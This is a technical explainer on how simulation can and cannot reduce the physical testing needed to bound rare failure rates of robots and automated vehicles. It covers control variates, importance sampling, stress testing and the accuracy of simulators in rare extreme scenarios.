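Most published correlations of 0.9 and above are measured across controllers, but the formula here needs the correlation across individual trials. *SceneRig* (2026), which rebuilds a scene in simulation from a single image, compared 100 physical episodes of two policies on five tasks with simulated copies. Across the ten policy–task pairs, simulated and physical success rates had a correlation of 0.92, but individual outcomes matched in only 69% of episodes. If success rates are near 50%, that match rate corresponds to a trial-level correlation of about 0.38. The simulator could then save about 14% of the physical trials, whereas using 0.92 in the formula would give 85%.

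With a correlation that low, a fixed weight of 1 would raise the variance by about 24%. According to Abuelsamen, combining with this weight helps only if the paired error *Y* − *S* varies less than the physical result *Y*. The best weight avoids the problem in theory because it shrinks towards zero as the correlation does, but the tester has to estimate it, and a small sample can give a poor estimate.

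### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested the idea on a robot arm with a method they call SureSim. Their first policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate. To test how well it would handle other objects, they collected about 120, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. The extra simulations used objects from an existing library of 3D models.

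Runs could earn partial credit, such as half a point for a successful grasp. Each paired "trial" consisted of one object's average score over five physical runs and its average score over 100 simulated runs from slightly varied positions, so 60 paired trials took 300 physical runs. Averaging matters because the outcome of a single run from a given position is very hard to predict. Varying the simulated positions probably raises the correlation between simulated and physical scores, and it requires no extra physical runs.

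| Policy and test | Correlation ρ | Extra simulated trials | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.72 | 700 | over 25% |
| General policy, four object positions | 0.59 | 2,100 | over 20% |
| General policy, three object positions | −0.05 | 2,100 | none |

All three tests used 60 paired trials and 90% confidence intervals. In the first, the average interval was 0.187 wide without the simulator and 0.16 with it. The results are averages over 100 random draws of 60 trials from the recorded ones.

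The last two rows describe the same policy in the same simulator, but one leaves out the hardest of the four positions. The physical robot's average score from the other three was 98%, so its results hardly varied, and the simulator could not predict the few that did. The paired errors varied about twice as much as the physical scores. A correlation measured on one set of scenarios may therefore not apply to another, and it can disappear when failures become rare.

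In the test with four positions, the extra simulations may also have come from the wrong distribution. The simulated robot scored 0.82 on average with the paired objects and 0.77 with the library objects. If that gap reflects a real difference between the two sets, it shifts the combined estimate by almost 5 points, and running more simulations would neither reveal nor remove the error. Badithela and colleagues note that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

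### Why the saving was smaller than the formula promises

With ρ = 0.72, *n* = 60 and *k* = 700, the formula predicts a 48% lower variance, so the 60 paired trials should have given an estimate as precise as about 115 physical trials alone would. The reported saving suggests they were equivalent to roughly 80.

An interval's width is proportional to the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, so a 48% cut in variance alone would make the interval only 28% narrower. SureSim's intervals were 14% narrower. The fixed weight explains little of the difference, because it was close to the best weight.

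Most of the shortfall comes from guaranteeing the interval's coverage. The formula gives the variance of the estimate, and turning that into an interval usually requires a normal approximation, which can fail with 60 trials. SureSim instead uses the betting intervals of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which are valid for any sample size and any distribution of bounded scores. These intervals have to allow for large values that the tester hasn't seen. Scores lie between 0 and 1, but paired errors can lie between −1 and 1, which doubles the range the interval has to allow for.

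Bernstein's inequality, an older bound for finite samples, shows the cost. If no result can be further than *b* from the mean, the interval extends on each side by

√(2σ²*L*/*n*) + *bL*/(3*n*), with *L* = ln(2/α)

where σ² is the variance of one result and α is the permitted error rate. The published variances are 0.104 for the physical scores and 0.054 for the paired errors. Using the errors reduces the first term from 0.102 to 0.073, which is the promised 28%. But it doubles the second term from 0.017 to 0.033, so the total falls by only 10%. With 600 paired trials the second term would matter much less, and the interval would be 22% narrower.

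Extra simulations could not close this gap. In the test with four positions, the interval stopped shrinking after about 500 extra simulations because the paired errors still came from only 60 objects. Badithela and colleagues also offer a hedged version for testers who don't trust their simulator. It allots a quarter of the permitted error to an interval from physical trials alone, so a useless simulator makes the estimate only slightly less precise.

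### Sixfold savings from replayed drives

The largest reported reduction in real trials comes from self-driving cars. Luo and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, used a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recordings of real drives. They had 138 intersection scenes with both real and simulated data, and 781 scenes with only simulated data. They estimated the mean distance to the nearest other vehicle. Real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and adding the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 83%. They calculated that matching this precision with real drives alone would take 807 scenes.

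That is close to the most the data could give, because even with a perfect simulator, 138 paired and 781 simulated scenes cannot be more informative than 919 real ones. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The simulator started from a recording of the drive it had to predict, and the same policy drove in simulation and in reality. Distance is also a continuous quantity that varies in every scene, whereas a collision indicator would have been zero in nearly all of them.

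The same method reduced the variance by only 0.3% on a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how accurately the robot followed speed commands in 200 paired trials, and the correlation between real and simulated errors was 0.07.

Luo and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. The prediction can therefore vary by scenario, which helps because a simulator may be reliable for slow turns and misleading for fast ones. The correlation rose to 0.62, but training took 50 of the 200 paired trials, and the tester cannot reuse those in the estimate. They write that getting the same precision without simulation would take 38% more physical tests. That figure apparently compares 200 physical trials with the 145 paired trials needed for the estimate, and leaves out the 50 used for training. Including those brings the total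 to 195, a saving of only 5 trials.

Training the network on other data avoids using up paired runs. In a comparison of two kinds of driving simulation, a network trained only on other types of traffic scene still improved the correlation. The warehouse makers could perhaps train such a network on records from other buildings and keep all their paired missions for the estimate.

### Intervals that are too narrow

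Luo and colleagues compute their intervals from *Chebyshev's inequality*, which limits the chance of an error larger than ε to the variance divided by ε². These intervals are valid if the tester knows the true variance, but with few paired trials the tester has only an estimate, which may be too low.

Badithela and colleagues checked the consequences by treating one simulator setting as reality and another, with different lighting, as the simulator. They used 100 paired trials, with a correlation of 0.97, and up to 2,000 extra simulations. As they added simulations, the control-variate intervals contained the true mean less often. This test is somewhat rough because they estimated the "true" mean from only 400 held-out trials. At higher confidence levels, the intervals were also wider than those from the "real" trials alone, because Chebyshev's inequality gives very loose bounds when the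 permitted error is small.

An estimated variance can be badly misleading when failures are rare. If 300 paired warehouse missions produce no strike in either version, every paired error is zero, so their estimated variance is also zero. Using that variance amounts to assuming that the simulator never misses a strike because it missed none in 300 missions. With a weight of 1, the only uncertainty left in the calculation comes from the 10 million simulated missions. The makers would report a strike rate of one in a million and an upper limit of about 2.4 in a million, well within the owner's requirement.

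### Weighting physical trials by bets

In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Chen, Mahboob and Weng use simulators in a different way. Their estimate contains only physical results, and the simulators decide how much weight each one gets. Before each trial, a bank of simulators predicts the average result *m* and its variance *v*. The tester compares *m* with the running estimate θ and sets a stake

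*b* = *c*|*m* − θ|/*v*, capped at 1

where *c* is a chosen constant between 0 and 1. After the trials, the estimate is the average of the physical results weighted by their stakes. If all the stakes were equal, this would be the plain average. Simulators that predict the physical results well gain influence over later stakes.

Unequal weights can bias an estimate, so the method has to earn its keep. Let *w*ₜ be the share of the total weight on trial *t*, σₜ² the variance of its result given that weight, and δₜ the difference between its expected result given that weight and the true mean. The weighted estimate has a lower mean squared error than the plain average of *n* trials exactly when

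σ²/*n* − Σ *w*ₜ²σₜ² > (Σ *w*ₜδₜ)²

The left side is the reduction in variance and the right side is the squared bias.

The stakes become small once the running estimate is close to *m*, so later results hardly change the estimate. It therefore tends to settle near the simulators' prediction, which helps if the prediction is good. In the paper's experiments, the version that beat plain averaging most consistently used the true mean as *m*, which no tester would know. There is no guarantee of how closely the practical version approaches this ideal.

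For a small robot arm that moved a bucket to a target, most of the simulator banks made the practical version more accurate than plain averaging, even though the banks were invented probability distributions with no connection to the robot. A deliberately skewed bank did not help. The comparison used 90 overlapping windows of 30 trials, all drawn from the same 119 trials, so it is much weaker evidence than 90 separate experiments. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines the method with confidence sequences, so a tester could also stop at any time.

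None of this helps with the warehouse strikes. The makers have 300 physical results, all zero, and any weighted average of zeros is zero.

### The simulator cannot vouch for failures it misses

For an upper bound on a rare failure, the makers can return to the identity *p* = *q* + *u* − *f*. False alarms only lower *p*, so

*p* ≤ *q* + *u*

The real failure probability *p* is at most the simulated failure probability *q* plus the probability *u* of a failure the simulator doesn't predict. The 10 million simulated missions bound *q* very tightly. Only paired missions can bound *u*, and by the zero-failure formula, 300 of them without a failure bound it at about 1%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the makers have to divide the permitted 5% chance of error between the two bounds. Giving nearly all of it to *u* yields *p* ≤ 1.00%, slightly worse than the 0.99% that the same 300 missions give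 without a simulator.

The decomposition does help when failures are common and the simulator predicts them. Suppose the physical robot drops a box in 30 of 300 missions, the simulator predicts all 30 drops, and the simulated failure rate over millions of missions is 10%. The physical results alone give an upper bound of 13.3% on the failure rate. Adding the 1% bound on unpredicted drops to the simulated rate gives a bound of about 11%.

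For strikes, the simulator offers no gain until *u* is below one in 100,000. Showing that takes about 300,000 clean paired missions, as many as the makers would need without a simulator.

### Recall times precision

The bound on *u* holds however well or badly the simulator predicts strikes. If the makers knew that it predicted them well, they might hope to need far fewer physical missions. Iyanda and Arief calculated in October 2026 how much a good predictor can reduce the number needed when failures are rare.

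As failures become rarer, the share of variance that a predictor removes tends to the share of failures it predicts times the share of its predicted failures that happen, or

recall × precision

To see why, square the scenario-level correlation between *Y* and *S*, writing *a* for the probability that a mission fails both physically and in simulation:

ρ² = (*a* − *pq*)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)]

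When *p* and *q* are tiny, 1 − *p* and 1 − *q* are almost 1, and *pq* is negligible beside *a* if the simulator does much better than chance. This leaves *a*²/(*pq*), which is (*a*/*p*) × (*a*/*q*), or recall times precision.

Iyanda and Arief derived the result for electricity networks, where a detailed grid simulator computes whether a power line or transformer will be overloaded on a given day. Each run takes a lot of computation, so they trained a classifier to predict the simulator's output from the temperature, the demand forecast and storm warnings. For the warehouse, the robot simulator replaces the classifier, and a physical mission replaces the grid simulation. The algebra is unchanged because it uses only how often two yes-or-no outcomes occur separately and together. The result still requires paired and extra missions from the same operating distribution, and a simulator that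 nobody tuned on the paired missions.

Precision matters as much as recall, and when failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make precision poor. Suppose strikes happen once in 100,000 missions, and the simulator predicts 90% of them but also gives a false alarm once in 1,000 missions. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are then real, and using the simulator removes less than 1% of the variance.

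A simulator that closely matches ordinary missions can still fail on extreme ones. Iyanda and Arief considered a predictor and a load that follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.98. The predictor removed 54% of the variance at an outage probability of one in 1,000, but only 38% at one in a million. They prove that this share falls to zero as the outage probability approaches zero, for any such pair with a correlation below 1. Their best trained classifier removed 60% to 64% over the same range, because the causes of extreme load in their model were visible in the weather and the forecast.

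The features a predictor uses also limit how much variance it can remove, however good the algorithm. Suppose each warehouse scenario that the simulator describes as dangerous leads to a strike only half the time, because the outcome also depends on details missing from the description, such as exactly when a worker turns around. Then even an ideal simulator removes only half the variance.

In Sohail and colleagues' camera-noise experiment, the simulator predicted failures with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.67. If the warehouse simulator predicted strikes equally well, it would remove about 64% of the variance in the estimated strike rate. Estimating a strike rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% would then take about 15 million physical missions, compared with about 40 million without a simulator. Halving the strike rate would still double the number of missions needed.

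These savings also require physical failures, because the tester must estimate the weight β from them. In Iyanda and Arief's experiments, runs with only about two observed outages gave unreliable intervals, and the correction could increase the variance. With about 20 or more outages, the intervals contained the true value about as often as their stated confidence implied. At the owner's limit on the strike rate, observing 20 strikes would take about 2 million missions among real workers.

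The grid researchers could generate outages with little computation by simulating mostly hot days with high demand. When they trained the same classifier on 10,000 ordinary days instead, it removed 34% of the variance at an outage probability of one in 1,000, 5% at one in 10,000, and none at lower probabilities. The makers' 300 physical missions are all ordinary. If the simulator predicts one strike per million missions, there is a 0.03% chance that it predicted a strike in any of the 300, so they provide almost no information about the precision of its strike predictions. The makers would learn more about that precision by physically staging scenarios in which the simulator predicts a strike, with a dummy in place of the worker.

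## How are very rare failures estimated inside a simulator?

The makers ran 10 million simulated missions and found only ten strikes that they could stage with a dummy. Ten strikes are also too few to estimate the simulated strike rate *q* precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 strikes per million missions.

With *N* simulated missions drawn from the operating distribution (plain *Monte Carlo* sampling), the standard error of the estimate is √[*q*(1 − *q*)/*N*]. Dividing by *q* gives a relative error of about 1/√(*Nq*) when failures are rare, so the precision depends only on how many failures the tester expects to see. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side. For it to extend only 10% of *q*,

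2/√(*Nq*) = 0.1, so *N* = 400/*q*

The tester needs about 400 failures, however rare they are. At one strike per million missions, that means 400 million simulated missions.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

*Importance sampling* reduces this number by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and giving each one a smaller weight. With *U*(*x*) again the probability of scenario *x* in actual use, let *D*(*x*) be its probability in the distribution that the tester samples from. Multiplying and dividing by *D* turns an average over real use into an average over the tester's sample:

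*q* = Σ *S*(*x*)*U*(*x*) = Σ *S*(*x*)[*U*(*x*)/*D*(*x*)]*D*(*x*)

The tester draws *N* scenarios from *D*, adds up the weights *w*(*x*) = *U*(*x*)/*D*(*x*) of those that end in failure, and divides by *N*. If a worker kneels behind a pallet in 2 of every 100,000 real missions and in 1 of every 10 simulated ones, each simulated strike in that scenario counts as 0.0002 of a strike. The estimate is unbiased as long as *D* gives some probability to every scenario that can end in failure.

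A textbook example is the chance that a standard normal variable (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) exceeds 5, which is 2.9 in ten million. Plain sampling needs about 1.3 billion draws for 10% precision. Suppose the tester draws from a bell curve centred at 5 instead. About half the draws now exceed 5, and the ratio of the two curves gives the weight

*w*(*x*) = *e*^(12.5 − 5*x*)

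Let *Z* be the weight if a draw exceeds 5 and zero otherwise. Its mean is *q*, and the mean of *Z*² is *e*²⁵ times the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 10, which comes to 6.7*q*². The variance of *Z* is therefore 5.7*q*². The number of draws needed is about 384 × 5.7, or 2,200. (The 384 is the more exact value of the 400 above.)

It is tempting to move the centre further out, so that nearly every draw is a failure, but this makes the estimate much worse.

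| Centre of the sampling curve | Share of draws above 5 | Draws needed for 10% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 0.00003% | 1.3 billion |
| 3 | 2.3% | 23,000 |
| 5 | 50% | 2,200 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 180,000 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 460 million |

With the centre at 10, most draws have almost no weight, because values near 10 hardly ever occur under the original curve. Most of the probability above 5 lies just above 5, where this sampler rarely draws. A sample of 2,200 draws would typically give an estimate thousands of times too low.

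The usual warning sign is a small *effective sample size*, calculated from the weights of the observed failures:

*n*(eff) = (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*²

The effective number of failures equals the actual number if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest combined. In a sample of 2,200 draws centred at 5, about 1,100 are failures and their effective number is about 330. With the centre at 10, all 2,200 are failures, but their effective number is usually 1 or 2.

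### Searching for a good sampling distribution

The ideal distribution contains only failures, in the same relative proportions as in real use. Every weight would then equal *q*, so a single draw would give *q* exactly. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing *q*, but a tester can approximate it in stages if the simulator reports a graded score, such as the smallest distance between the robot and a person.

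The *cross-entropy method* does this by refitting an adjustable distribution, for example a bell curve with a movable centre.

1. Simulate a batch of scenarios from the current distribution, starting with the operating distribution.
2. Keep the most dangerous 1%, say, and use their cut-off as a temporary definition of failure. Once the cut-off passes the real definition, use the real one.
3. Refit the distribution to the scenarios that meet this definition, weighting each by *U*/*D*.
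4. Repeat until the distribution produces plenty of real failures. Then draw a fresh sample from it and calculate the weighted estimate.

For the normal variable, with large batches, the centre moves from 0 to 2.7 in the first round and to 5.2 in the second.

*Subset simulation*, also called multilevel splitting, splits one rare event into a series of fairly common ones and uses no weights. The chance that the variable exceeds 5 equals the chance that it exceeds 1.28, times the chance that it exceeds 2.33 given that it exceeds 1.28, and so on through 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 to 5. Each of the first six probabilities is 10% and the last is about 29%, which multiply to 2.9 in ten million.

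To estimate each factor, the tester keeps the tenth of the draws that passed the current level and makes many slightly altered copies of them. The tester throws out any copy that falls back below the level and accepts the others in a way that keeps common scenarios more common than rare ones. Reaching 10% precision would take about 150,000 draws if all the copies were independent, but it takes more because copies resemble their originals. However, the tester doesn't have to guess what shape the sampling distribution should have.

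### Finding a failure is a different task

In *adaptive stress testing*, an adversary learns to make the simulated robot collide. At every time step, it chooses a disturbance, such as an error in the robot's camera or a worker's change of direction, and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward. If the mission ends without a collision, it receives a penalty, which is larger if the robot never came close to one. Reinforcement learning trains the adversary by trial and error over many simulated missions to increase its total reward. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the highest total belongs to the most probable series of disturbances that ends in a collision, provided the penalty is large enough.

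Searching for failures in a simulator yields a collision, or a way of producing collisions, but not the rate at which they occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. If an adversary causes a collision in nine missions out of ten, that collision could still happen weekly or never in ordinary operation. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that failure-finding methods also tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored.

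An engineer who wants to fix the robot may be satisfied with finding one failure at a time, but the warehouse owner needs the total probability of all failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that a method that estimates this total also finds individual failures, including the most likely one. The makers could stage those failures with their dummy.

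### A confident underestimate

Suppose the system in the normal example also fails when the variable drops below −4. This happens 32 times in a million, about 110 times as often as a value above 5. A tester who knows only about the upper failures draws 2,200 values from the curve centred at 5. The chance that any of them falls below −4 is practically zero. The estimate is near 2.9 in ten million, which is 110 times too low. Nothing in the sample indicates a problem, and the tester reports an error of 10% and an effective sample size of 330.

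The estimator is still unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples is correct. About once in 10¹⁹ draws, a value below −4 would turn up with a weight of around 100 trillion. Unbiasedness doesn't help someone with only one sample, which will almost certainly contain no such value.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result and shows that it affects standard methods. In the paper's two-dimensional test problem, failures could happen in two separate ways. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of them and underestimated the probability by about half, though its estimated relative error was mostly below 5%. Subset simulation's estimates were 30–40% too low. Cross-entropy with two bell curves did well, but a tester would have to know that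 two were needed.

Testers can try several starting points, or relax the definition of failure until they can check the answer with plain sampling. Neither method will reliably reveal a failure region that has no near misses around it.

### What a guarantee costs

A more systematic precaution is to draw only a share α of the scenarios from the dangerous distribution and the rest from the operating distribution. No weight can then exceed *W* = 1/(1 − α). Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this limit to derive an upper bound that is valid for any number of runs. (A viable initial set is a set of starting conditions from which a system should be able to meet its specification.) With probability at least 1 − β,

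*q* ≤ *Z̄* + √[2*V* ln(2/β)/*N*] + 7*W* ln(2/β)/[3(*N* − 1)]

where *Z̄* is the weighted estimate and *V* is the sample variance of the weighted results. As in Bernstein's inequality, the last term allows for failures that the tester hasn't seen.

For a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights, a million runs gave a bound of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. The bound had a confidence level of 99.9999% and was close to the true rate of about 1.37%, but a failure rate above 1% is not very rare.

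The last term makes the bound too loose at lower failure rates. At 95% confidence it is about 8.6*W*/*N*, so even a test with no failures gives a weaker bound than the rule of three. In the normal example with the hidden failures below −4, drawing half of the 2,200 values from the original curve would still miss those failures about 97% of the time. The bound would be at least 0.78%, which is correct but about 240 times the true rate. If the warehouse makers simulated another 10 million missions in this way, the last term alone would be 1.7 in a million, as high as the ordinary 95% bound from their 10 strikes in 10 million plain missions.

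A better formula could reduce the 8.6, but not below about 3. Whatever distribution a tester samples from, some set of scenarios that makes up one in a million real missions will make up at most one in a million simulated ones. If the robot fails in exactly that set, the tester needs about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Importance sampling gives precise estimates for failure regions the tester has found, but protecting against unknown ones takes as many runs as it does with plain sampling.

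Arief and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if a scenario causes a failure, every scenario at least as extreme in all respects does too. Each safe run then proves that all scenarios milder in every respect are safe. They count everything not yet proved safe as a possible failure, fit a slightly larger region around it with a neural network, and search for the most likely point in each part of that region. They then sample around all of these points at once. Since the fitted region contains every real failure, its probability is an upper bound on *q*.

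They applied this to a simulated car following a human driver who changes speed at random 15 times in a minute. They report that about 1,000 runs, or 400 seconds of computing, are enough to assess whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation. The evidence for monotonicity was a set of plots that each varied two of the first five speed changes and held the other 13 fixed. The assumption is plausible for braking, since harder braking by the car in front is nearly always more dangerous. It would be much harder to defend in a warehouse, where a worker who walks faster may be out of the robot's way before it arrives.

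### From simulated highways to a commercial truck

These methods have been tested mainly on automated driving. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated a two-kilometre stretch of a Californian highway with five other vehicles, controlled by models learned from recorded traffic. They used the cross-entropy method to estimate how often the time to collision fell below various thresholds. This method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

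| Estimated rate at the strictest threshold | Rate per million runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, 1.3 million runs | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Plain sampling, 100,000 runs | 20 | 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | 19.8 | 8.9 |

The comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) used to find the sampling distribution. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have given a standard error of about 4.5, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. The method did better on a second controller that steered by camera, because the settings carried over and the search took only 20,000 runs.

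The cross-entropy estimates may also be too low. Seven of the eight published estimates are lower than the corresponding plain ones, two of them by about 2.5 standard errors. The eight comparisons are not independent because the thresholds overlap, but a missed failure region would produce the same pattern.

Long scenarios are also difficult because a scenario's weight is the product of one ratio for every decision by every other driver, and a product of hundreds of ratios can vary enormously. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, kept most ratios at 1 by letting the surrounding cars drive normally nearly all the time. A neural network, trained only on the critical moments, set how often one nearby car made a dangerous manoeuvre.

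On a simulated 400-metre drive, this raised the crash rate from about one in 6 million to one in 300. Estimating the original rate to within 30% took about 91,000 drives on average instead of 190 million. One version of the training led to an underestimate of the crash rate. Feng and colleagues could see the error because they had also simulated 234 million drives in ordinary traffic. Most testers wouldn't have this comparison, since they would use importance sampling to avoid running so many drives.

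They then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. Reaching the same 30% precision took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with their estimates of 25 million and 21 million runs in ordinary virtual traffic. But a type of crash that the trained traffic causes in fewer than about 2% of runs could easily be absent from all 156, even if it accounts for most crashes in ordinary traffic.

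Such studies have usually tested simple academic controllers. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) worked with Torc Robotics to test the driving software of a commercial automated truck. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A widely used academic driver model crashed in 40% of plain simulations. The commercial software did not crash in any of 2,000, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on its crash rate in this scenario.

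After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in about 95% of 300 further runs. The collisions were very similar, and the noise that caused them was extremely improbable, although the reward is supposed to favour probable noise. Warner and colleagues also trained a diffusion model to generate noise, using the sequences that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle. Its noise caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and far more probable. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. They attribute the other five to the planning software.

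The study gives no failure probability, although its title includes the words "importance sampling". To get one, the team would have to weight each collision by the probability of its noise under the original noise model, divided by the probability of that noise under the trained model. Even then, the result would apply to a noise model that the team chose as a pessimistic limit and did not measure on real sensors. That model also adds independent noise at every time step, whereas a real sensor might be wrong in the same direction for several seconds.

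Warner and colleagues write that the sim-to-real gap "remains unexplored" in their work. O'Kelly and colleagues say that their probability is meaningful only if the traffic model is right. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates agree on average with those from their own simulated traffic. The warehouse makers could use any of these methods to determine *q* to within 10% and find many more simulated strikes to stage. But the bound on the real strike rate would still be 1%, because it comes from the 300 physical missions.

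## Is the simulator accurate where the rare failures occur?

Engineers tune and check a simulator on data that nearly always comes from ordinary operation. The warehouse robot's makers have recordings of 300 uneventful missions. Importance sampling then uses most of the simulated runs on scenarios that resemble none of those recordings, such as a worker sprinting out from behind a pallet while the robot brakes on a wet floor. As the sampling method improves, the makers know less about whether the simulator is accurate in the scenarios the method selects.

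*Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on predicting road crashes, argues that driving simulators can match overall traffic statistics and still miss fatal collisions. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) describes the same weakness in low-fidelity models, which tend to match high-fidelity ones well in some regions and hardly at all in others.

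### A 10% error in the spread

Suppose a strike happens whenever the robot's stopping distance exceeds a threshold, and stopping distances follow a normal distribution. The simulator has the average right, but the spread is 10% larger in reality than in simulation.

| Threshold, in simulated standard deviations above the mean | Simulated probability | Real probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 18% | 1.1 |
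| 2 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.32% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 32 in a million | 138 in a million | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.29 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 9.6 |

If the real spread is *s* times the simulated one, a threshold *t* simulated standard deviations away is only *t*/*s* real ones away. For large *t*, the real probability is then higher by a factor of about

*s* × *e*^[(*t*²/2)(1 − 1/*s*²)]

The exponent grows with the square of *t*, so an error that hardly matters for common events can dominate the estimate for rare ones. If the real spread were instead 10% smaller than the simulated one, the five-deviation event would be about 20 times rarer than the simulator predicts.

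Ordinary missions would probably not reveal the error. In 300 missions, the makers would expect about 48 stopping distances beyond the first threshold if the simulator were right and about 55 if it were wrong, but chance alone typically shifts this count by 6. Estimating the spread from all 300 distances would work better, but the estimate would be accurate only to within about 8%. The real chance of exceeding the fifth threshold could then be between a tenth and six times the simulated figure.

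Importance sampling needs about 2,200 simulated draws to estimate the simulated chance of failure to within 10%. For the real chance to be within 10% of the simulated one, the simulated spread has to be within 0.4% of the real spread, and checking that would take roughly 140,000 physical measurements.

Even those measurements would not be enough if the real distribution isn't normal. Student's *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom looks much like a normal curve but has heavier tails. Scaled to the same spread, it produces values more than two standard deviations above the mean 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the normal, but values more than five standard deviations above the mean are about 2,300 times as common as under the normal.

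### Tyres, contacts, sensors and people

Tyre models, for example, lose accuracy near the limit of friction, where emergency manoeuvres happen. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) studied the J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the car reached sideways accelerations of about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt.

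The team then drove two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper in a car park. The car turned through 179 and 171 degrees, close to the simulated average of 182, so the simulator reproduced the geometry of the turn. But peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times higher in simulation, while the simulated body rolled only about a tenth as much. The simulated car was driving faster, which explains part of the difference in acceleration but makes the low roll more suspicious, since harder cornering should produce more roll. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

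Some simulated failures may not occur outside the simulator. Of 1,152 simulated J-turns, a quarter began half a second after the software placed the car on the road, and all of those failed, most likely because the suspension was still settling. Real cars don't drop onto the road just before a manoeuvre, but a search for failures would find these runs very quickly.

*SceneFactory-3D* (2026) tested simulated vehicles on slippery patches, but warns that its simulator is not calibrated and that its safety metrics are not evidence about real roads.

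High-speed contact causes similar problems. *Physical AI* lists unexpected slipping and jamming among the symptoms of wrong simulated dynamics, and recommends replaying the same commands in simulation and on the robot to compare the responses. This is a good test, but commands from ordinary missions only check ordinary forces, and a robot that has never hit a loaded pallet at full speed has no recording of that collision to replay.

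Sensor errors matter most when they last. Suppose a camera system processes ten frames a second and misses a person in 10% of them. If the simulator treats misses as independent, the probability of ten in a row is one in ten billion. If the misses instead come in one-second dropouts, the robot loses sight of the person about six times a minute. The average detection rate is the same in both cases, so comparing averages would not reveal the difference. In Fremont and colleagues' track experiment, the car hit the dummy once, after its software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

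People's reactions in emergencies are probably the hardest to simulate. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulated a car following another that brakes suddenly. With the default settings of a standard driver model, the following car kept such a large gap that it never hit the one in front, so the estimated crash rate would have been zero. The researchers had to add more aggressive drivers to get realistic risks.

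Data on real reactions are scarce for ethical reasons. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) studied people deciding whether to give way to a vehicle, but the experiment had to rule out any collision, which made the setting artificial. Earlier versions in virtual reality allowed more realistic movement because a virtual collision could not injure anyone. The new study is the first to check those results in the real world.

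A simulator can also get the frequency of each condition right but the frequency of their combinations wrong. *Simulating the Unseen* points out that simulators nearly always vary physical parameters independently. If wet floors and fogged cameras each occur in one mission in 100, such a simulator combines them in one mission in 10,000. But if both happen when someone leaves the loading door open in the rain, they could occur together in one real mission in 100.

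### Few studies compare near-failures

Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies, of which 107 compare sensor data or perception, 34 report safety outcomes such as crashes, and only three report near misses or safety distances. They call for sets of paired tests that separate routine scenarios from those close to failure. Existing comparisons of failures are small, and most use deliberately disturbed inputs.

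*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared three driving controllers on a 1:16 scale car and in a simulated copy of its track. In normal driving, the researchers found no significant difference between simulated and physical steering angles, although the cars' positions on the track did differ. They then corrupted the camera images in 285 tests with effects such as blur, noise or changed brightness. The outcome was equally severe in both settings in 58% of tests, worse on the physical car in 27%, and worse in simulation in 15%. Changed brightness had one of the largest effects, with one controller completing 7 of 15 such tests in simulation but only 1 of 15 on the physical car.

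Attacks designed to fool the controller's neural network had the opposite result. Of 36 such tests, 16 went worse in simulation than on the physical car and none went better, possibly because real camera noise disrupts the attack. The simulator therefore underestimated one cause of failure and overestimated another, so no single correction factor would fix both.

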